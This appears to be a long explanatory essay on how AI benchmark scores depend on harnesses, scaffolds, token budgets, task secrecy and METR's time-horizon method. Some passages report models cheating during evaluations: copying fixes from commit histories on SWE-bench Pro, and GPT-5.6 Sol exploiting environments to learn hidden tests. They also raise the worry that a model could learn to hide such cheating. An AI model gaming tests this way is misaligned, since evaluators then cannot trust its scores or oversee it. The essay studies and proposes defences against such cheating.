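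Reasoning effort greatly affects the Standard score but barely changes the Adapter score. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Adapter was also cheaper in every row.

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, they are 62.7% and 98.6%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the "max" row, before the published version gave 99.9%, which matches the "high" row. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance.

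OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT and Codex use the same settings. On this argument, the official harness put Sol at a disadvantage that its users don't face.

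ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that only a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison across companies. Noqta reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but permit general settings open to every API user. That rule seems sensible for avoiding tuned results, but Adapter scores from two companies would still reflect the quality of each company's memory features as well as its model.

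Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was therefore very large, but much smaller than the published comparison implied.

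### How far the setup moves a score

Most measured effects are smaller than this. Epoch AI reports in its newsletter, Gradient Updates, that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Prompts mattered less in simple question answering. Epoch tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the GPQA Diamond science questions with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch found no statistically significant difference.

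The API used to reach a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own API implementation and the standard one that many testers use. Both are developers' figures for their own models.

Epoch tested companies that host open-weight models by running the same models on GPQA Diamond through each host. Some hosts cut answers short, or rejected requests because too many had arrived. Amazon Bedrock, reached through the reseller OpenRouter, did not receive the reasoning setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem for testers who want results soon after a release. Epoch counted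 persistent errors as wrong answers to expose these problems, but it normally resolves such errors before publishing scores on its Hub.

None of this would disturb a ranking if every model gained or lost equally. Rankings suffer when a scaffold helps some models more than others, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate the two effects. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models:

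reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S is the same for particular scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the T and E terms but doesn't change S/s. If S were as large as M, a test with one scaffold could never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it had. Four scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.8.

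Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for single benchmarks are imprecise.

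*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined entries on the public SWE-bench leaderboard and found a median range of 15.6 points between scaffolds with the model held fixed. Teams submitted those entries at different times and with different amounts of effort, which probably accounts for part of the spread. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller scaffold effect in a more controlled experiment, which ran three open-weight models in three general-purpose scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. However, one model, Inkling, lost 5.8–7.5 points in one scaffold. Competent general scaffolds may now give most strong models similar coding scores, with exceptions that a tester can't predict.

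The scaffold still affected token use in the controlled experiment. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Under a tight token budget, that difference would also make the scores differ.

### Counting tokens

A budget needs a unit, and a simple count of tokens is misleading for agents. The scaffold sends the whole record back at every step, so the model reads early messages again and again. CAISI therefore counts weighted tokens:

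weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model receives it. A piece of text uses 25% as much of the budget as the same amount of output when the model first receives it, and 2% each time after that.

A run with 200,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens has a weighted count of 492,000, just under CAISI's limit of 500,000 for a SWE-bench Verified task. The output contributes 200,000, the unique input 92,000 and the total input 200,000. If the record grew evenly, the run had about 50 steps. Another 50 steps at the same pace would double the output and the unique input, but raise the total input to about 40 million. The weighted count would then be 1,384,000, or 2.8 times as much for twice the steps. The formula still penalises long runs,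 though far less than a plain count would.

The weights resemble companies' prices, which are also lower for text that a model has read before, but they don't match every company's. At the prices CAISI lists, new input costs 17% as much as output for GPT-5.4 mini and 50% as much for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stored input costs 1.7% as much as output for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Equal weighted budgets can therefore cost different amounts of money, and a tester interested in what an attacker could afford would need to set the limit in dollars.

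Epoch AI sets a larger budget for the same benchmark. It allows 2 million tokens of uncached input and output, plus 20 million tokens of cached input. A run that used both allowances in full would come to at least 900,000 under CAISI's formula. Epoch has seen models reach these limits only in abnormal cases, such as an endless loop, so its budget hardly affects the scores.

To see whether a budget is limiting a model's score, METR plots the score the agent would have had at each smaller budget and checks whether the curve levels off. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

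### The prompt from Z.ai

The prompt from Z.ai shows how hard it is to say what "the same" means. It asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without it. The other models probably didn't get this prompt, since the scores CAISI lists for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on these tests match, after rounding, those it published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

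GLM-5.2's ranking depended on this choice. With the prompt, it beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three mathematics tests. A loss of even 5% would have put it last among the five models on all three.

The exception was unfair to the other four if "identical conditions" is read strictly. But if the prompt mainly helped the grader find the answer, withholding it would have meant counting formatting errors as mathematical ones. CAISI already lets developers recommend settings such as temperature and reasoning length, and few people would call that favouritism. The other four were also scoring 95% or more, so a better prompt could not have raised their scores much.

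The weak point is that asking for an explanation and a confidence score might improve a model's mathematics as well as fix the format of its answers. CAISI could have separated the two effects by running every model with both prompts and publishing both sets of scores. Failing that, a uniform rule could let every developer supply a prompt that specifies only the form of the answer. The prompts would then differ, but every developer would have the same permission, which is also how METR treats scaffolds.

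### What a careful report states

A reader can interpret an agent score only if the report names the scaffold and its version. Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Otherwise, a later model might have seemed better merely because Epoch tested it after the upgrade.

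The report should also give the budget, its unit and some evidence of whether the limit cut off useful work. It should state the reasoning setting, since changing that setting alone moved Astra's Standard score between 17.5% and 62.7%. Hardy and colleagues even treat one model at two reasoning levels as two models.

The number of runs affects how much of a gap between scores could be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated an unchanged 15-task test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. That difference is half the largest one the experiment found between scaffolds, which was 26.7 points. METR's six runs per task make a chance difference of this size less likely.

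Testers can catch faults in their setup by reproducing someone else's published result. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the center reproduced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 figures on that coding benchmark in Codex. CAISI's repeat of Z.ai's published scores served the same purpose.

Testing the models in a second scaffold shows whether their ranking depends on the first. On τ-bench, ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models in the 15-task experiment, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold and with Sonnet in another. CAISI uses a different ReAct agent, and 15 tasks are too few to conclude that ReAct is a poor design. But CAISI's agent results would be more convincing if it reran a sample of its tasks with every model in a second general-purpose scaffold and reported whether the ranking changed.

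## Keeping tasks unseen and runs honest

Contamination or cheating can inflate a model's score even when every model gets the same agent and budget. Keeping the tasks secret helps only against contamination, because a model can still cheat by exploiting a flaw in a test environment it has never seen.

### Degrees of secrecy

Public tasks are the easiest to check but also the easiest to contaminate. A developer that collects web pages for training can inadvertently include the original fixes for the issues in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in August 2024. In February 2026, it called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

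A tester can keep its tasks out of models' training data by writing them itself and never publishing them. CAISI did so with PortBench, which gives a model a command-line program in one programming language and asks for the same program in another. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model compared worse with American models on PortBench than on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the type of work, since the model also lagged on a hacking test that CAISI drew from an existing university platform. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

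Private tasks become less private each time a tester uses them on a closed model, because the tester normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. In an agent test, the servers also receive every file the agent reads. The answer key stays with the tester, but a developer that kept the questions could work out the answers. A task that was new to the developer's first tested model may therefore not be new to the next one. Agreements to store nothing reduce the risk, but the tester usually can't check that the developer keeps to them.

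ARC Prize calls one set of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles "semi-private", which CAISI explains as meaning that a limited number of third parties may have seen them. CAISI also describes the set as uncontaminated, but semi-private status does not guarantee that.

Testers can at least hide the tasks from a system's developers. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch tested a Google system of that name on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The system solved 23 of 48. Epoch's staff entered the problems and retrieved the answers themselves, and the developers didn't see the problems or watch the system's workspaces during the test. The text presumably still passed through Google's computers, so this protection depended on Google keeping its word.

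NIST is trying the reverse arrangement, bringing the models to the data. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) described in July, data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them on the sequestered data with common metrics. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its scores.

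The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* lists the subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and cautions that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. Participation is voluntary, though, and companies may hesitate to hand over their most valuable models. The first three tests also provide little evidence about dangerous abilities.

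Another option is to use tasks newer than the model's training data. First Proof, a mathematics test, gave AI models unseen problems, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported a top score of 6 out of 10. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, so earlier models could not have trained on accepted solutions. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and a model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. But once someone publishes a proof, later models can train on it, so the test gets easier for them.

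Material that helps answer a private test question may already be public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

### Who holds the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the original terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It receives the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch keeps. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

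Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch accepts that it should have been more open with them.

OpenAI did its own test of o3 on the benchmark and claimed a score of 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running an independent test on held-out problems. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, dismissed the planned holdout as an illusion. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could get the missing solutions by paying others to do the same. Its rivals couldn't do this because they wouldn't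 see the problems in advance.

Romer was right that withholding only the solutions gives weak protection. Epoch later withheld some problems as well. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest set, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Romer's objection doesn't apply to those 20 unless their text reached OpenAI some other way. That may have happened, since Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes running GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4 by hand through the ChatGPT website.

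If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it has access to, they should do worse on the held-out ones. Epoch published this comparison for two models.

| Model and set | Score on problems not held out | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. Only the last row suggests an advantage from access, and with 53 held-out problems, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. However, both models did much better on the held-out part of Tier 4, so those 20 problems may be easier, which could hide a modest benefit from access. Scores from other companies' models on the same two parts would help to settle this, because those companies have access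 to neither.

OpenAI's access has not kept it permanently ahead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a corrected version of the benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Training for the topic

A developer that knows what a test is about can prepare for it without seeing the tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, makes this criticism of METR's time horizons. During 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published a description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of these tasks. Many of the 14 were capture-the-flag exercises or machine-learning engineering tasks. A company could buy or generate training material on those subjects, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its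 model's horizon.

The post doesn't claim that any company does this on purpose. It argues that developers already concentrate on these skills for commercial reasons, so the plot may show faster progress than models are making elsewhere. The effect could also work in reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours. There were only six of these, mostly security exercises. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on hacking for safety reasons, which would have shortened the measured horizon.

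METR staff replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One showed that the exponential trend holds with a different curve from the one METR fits to the results. Another, who co-wrote the original paper, disagreed with some of the post's claims but put the "limited number and distribution of tasks" near the top of his list of reasons people overrate or misread time horizons.

METR's published uncertainty reflects the small number of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the interval can't account for targeted training, which would shift the whole estimate. Training on security exercises may make a model truly better at them, so the score can be real and still be a poorer guide to software work that the developer didn't train for.

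### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't find mistakes in private tasks. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out a nonsensical formula in the first public example problem, which apparently no one had reported before. The mathematician who wrote the problem confirmed the error, and Epoch's page now has a corrected version. Outsiders can't check the hundreds of private problems this way.

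Epoch AI long underestimated how many FrontierMath problems were faulty. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and uses 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. Some errors were discovered only when models became good enough to contradict the answer key. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, and the model deserved credit for both.

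According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public.

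Each FrontierMath answer is a short piece of code that returns a mathematical object, and the grader gives one point or none. A small error in the problem or its answer key can therefore turn a correct solution into a zero. Epoch AI reports that all the scores rose on the corrected version, but the models ranked similarly. The old scores were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do. To use old results in its capabilities index, Epoch AI rescales them as if the faulty problems, which make up 43% of Tiers 1–3, were unsolvable. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's score rises from 50% to about 88%, and most of its apparent failures were due to faulty problems.

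Public benchmarks also contain many errors, but more people can look for them. After recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some of the tasks, which come from real software projects, are too strict, too vague or misleading.

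OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so a second audit is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one that covered the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests accept only the exact class names that the original programmers chose, which a model could get right only by luck or by having memorised the code. The two audits give different counts of bad tasks, but both counts are far too high to ignore. The second auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, so making a benchmark public doesn't guarantee that its faults will be fixed.

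A tester that keeps its tasks secret could publish old ones once every strong model can solve them, so that readers can see what the scores meant. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI's deal with Epoch presumably rules this out for FrontierMath.

### Cheating during the run

On SWE-bench Pro, some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes to the code. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Fresh tasks would not have solved the problem, because a model can copy a solution without prior knowledge of the task if the tester forgot to remove the file containing it.

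METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a more serious case. On METR's ReAct agent, Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested. In some runs it exploited the test environment to get information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
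| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but it underestimates a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting the runs as successes can overestimate a model, since finding an answer that the task was supposed to hide doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. It also gave a figure far beyond the task lengths that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

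Discarding the runs is neutral only if the remaining tasks are representative. For Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have revealed the most about the model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR therefore considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under either of the other rules, Sol would look far stronger than Opus 4.6.

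All three figures depend on METR catching the cheating. METR's report on Sol gives examples but does not describe how it flagged the runs, though its usual human review and the model's raw reasoning presumably helped. Any cheating METR missed would have counted as success, so even the lowest estimate could be too high. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different rates from the same model.

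METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore reassuring only if the tester has reason to think it would have caught the cheating.

### A procedure for testers

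A tester can guard against both problems in four steps.

1. Set aside a random part of the tasks and never publish it. Random selection makes the public and private parts about equally hard, which FrontierMath's Tier 4 split may not have been. Outside specialists should check a sample of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, because ordinary readers can't. The tester should also record which companies' servers have received each task, and replace tasks that have been used too often.

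2. Compare each model's public and private scores, then compare the gaps between models. Suppose the invented model Alder scores 70% on the public part and 50% on the private part, while Birch scores 60% and 55%. If the private tasks were merely harder, both models should lose a similar amount. Alder loses 15 points more than Birch, which is a reason to suspect contamination. It isn't proof, because with 50 private tasks each private score has a standard error of about 7 points.

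3. Have people review the runs that look suspicious, using the model's raw reasoning where the developer provides it. They should also read a random sample of the other runs to estimate how much cheating the first search missed. It would help if reviewers didn't know whose model they were judging. If a run exploited a fault in the environment, the tester should fix the fault and rerun that task for every model, since rerunning it only for the model that got caught would give that model an extra chance.

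4. Publish the results with cheating counted as failure, with those runs discarded, and with cheating counted as success, along with the number of flagged runs for each model. If the ranking stays the same under all three rules, readers can rely on it more. If it changes, as Sol's position did, the tester should leave the models unranked on that test.

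## Measuring ability in human working time

Readers can't compare a score of 60% on one set of tasks with 40% on another, because a score depends on how hard the tasks are. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. GPT-2 did little better than guessing on it, but leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, too close together to tell apart.

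METR's time horizon avoids both problems by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

### How METR calculates a horizon

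METR needs a human completion time for every task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits a scale built on ratios. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

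Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, using the scaffold it chose on the practice tasks. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. When it announced the method, METR reported that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time horizon is meaningful only if human time predicts success.

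METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. The curve has this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the task's human time, p is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The odds of success are p / (1 − p). When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the curve.

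Two horizons determine the slope of a published curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons on METR's original tasks as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Task length doubles 3.4 times between 27 and 289 minutes, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.4, and each doubling cuts the odds of success by about a third. The predicted success rate is 60% for a task of two and a half hours, 50% for one of just under five hours and 40% for one of nearly ten.

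Success rates therefore fall slowly as tasks get longer, and a model with a five-hour horizon still fails a fifth of tasks that take a person half an hour. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The two horizons it does publish, at 50% and 80%, don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

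A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Revisions to the scale

In January 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The total rose from 170 to 228. METR also moved its tests to the UK institute's Inspect software. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The table shows five of the 14, with 95% intervals in brackets.

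| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, original tasks | 50% horizon in minutes, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

All the new estimates in the table lie within the old intervals, but the older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, which made the trend steeper. METR's figure for the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits that it had no rigid rule for selecting them, so the measured trend depends partly on which tasks it had available.

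METR's comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 is probably more reliable than its figure for either model alone, because both models attempted the same tasks. Their intervals overlap a good deal, but the intervals reflect how the results might have varied with a different set of tasks, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that METR can't tell which model is better.

METR revised its figures again on 3 March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages steep slopes. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, which can place the 50% point at too long a task for a model that passes most of the tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, a drop of 17%.

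### Why long horizons are so uncertain

That correction was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

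One task can matter so much because the curve is shallow. With a slope of 0.4, a model that succeeds on 60% of ten-hour tasks has a horizon twice as long as one that succeeds on 50% of them. If METR had only ten tasks of about that length, one extra success would raise a model from 50% to 60%. The shorter tasks stabilize the fit, but they provide little information about a model that passes nearly all of them.

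METR also knows less about how long its longest tasks take people. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Lee explains that timings are scarce because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to make it.

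On 8 May 2026, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month, it could not get a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. By then the tasks could show that the best models had passed a certain point, but not how far past it they were or which was ahead.

### The November 2026 update

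METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Other testers can run the public models themselves, unlike the internal models in METR's study of Anthropic earlier that month.

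The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Kinniment and colleagues add a second measure, an index called MCI, with its own modelling method.

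Two of the new tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task is demanding because the judges design evaluations for a living, and a count of useful designs leaves out near misses. But an AI would have to do this kind of work well to run a research programme without people.

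The way companies train models could explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check the answer immediately. It's much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's older tasks all had success criteria that software could check, so its horizons were based on the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

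Open-ended work doesn't fit easily on a time scale. Fitting the logistic curve requires a clear pass or fail for every run and a human time for every task. But people may disagree about whether a research idea is good, and the time someone spent on it is a poor guide to how hard the task was. Adding such tasks makes the update more relevant to research but makes a single number in hours a worse summary.

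The new long tasks don't remove the doubt about human times either, since METR had to estimate how long they would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examines how much errors of this kind matter. The author, who writes under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's horizons without treating each human time as exact. AI wrote nearly all the code, which is public. The reanalysis had three main results:

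- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%.
- Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

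The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double, but the rate of growth and the order of the companies' models would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating recent progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. For now, the horizons are a better guide to the pace of progress than to how many hours of work a model can do.

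### Horizons and real work

The writer Ramez Naam published a broader objection, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, on the same day as METR's update. He argues that horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in actual research, citing data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of agents. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

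Those estimates come from forecasters, not from METR. The forecasters noticed that the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and used this rule to extend the chart to newer models. Any fault in METR's scale or in the rule therefore affects Naam's ratios. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR itself is four hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

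Part of the gap comes from whose time each side counts. METR times capable people who are new to the task, like freelancers or new employees. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task, which is just enough to apply METR's formula. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from the first two, using the geometric midpoint of each range.

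| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

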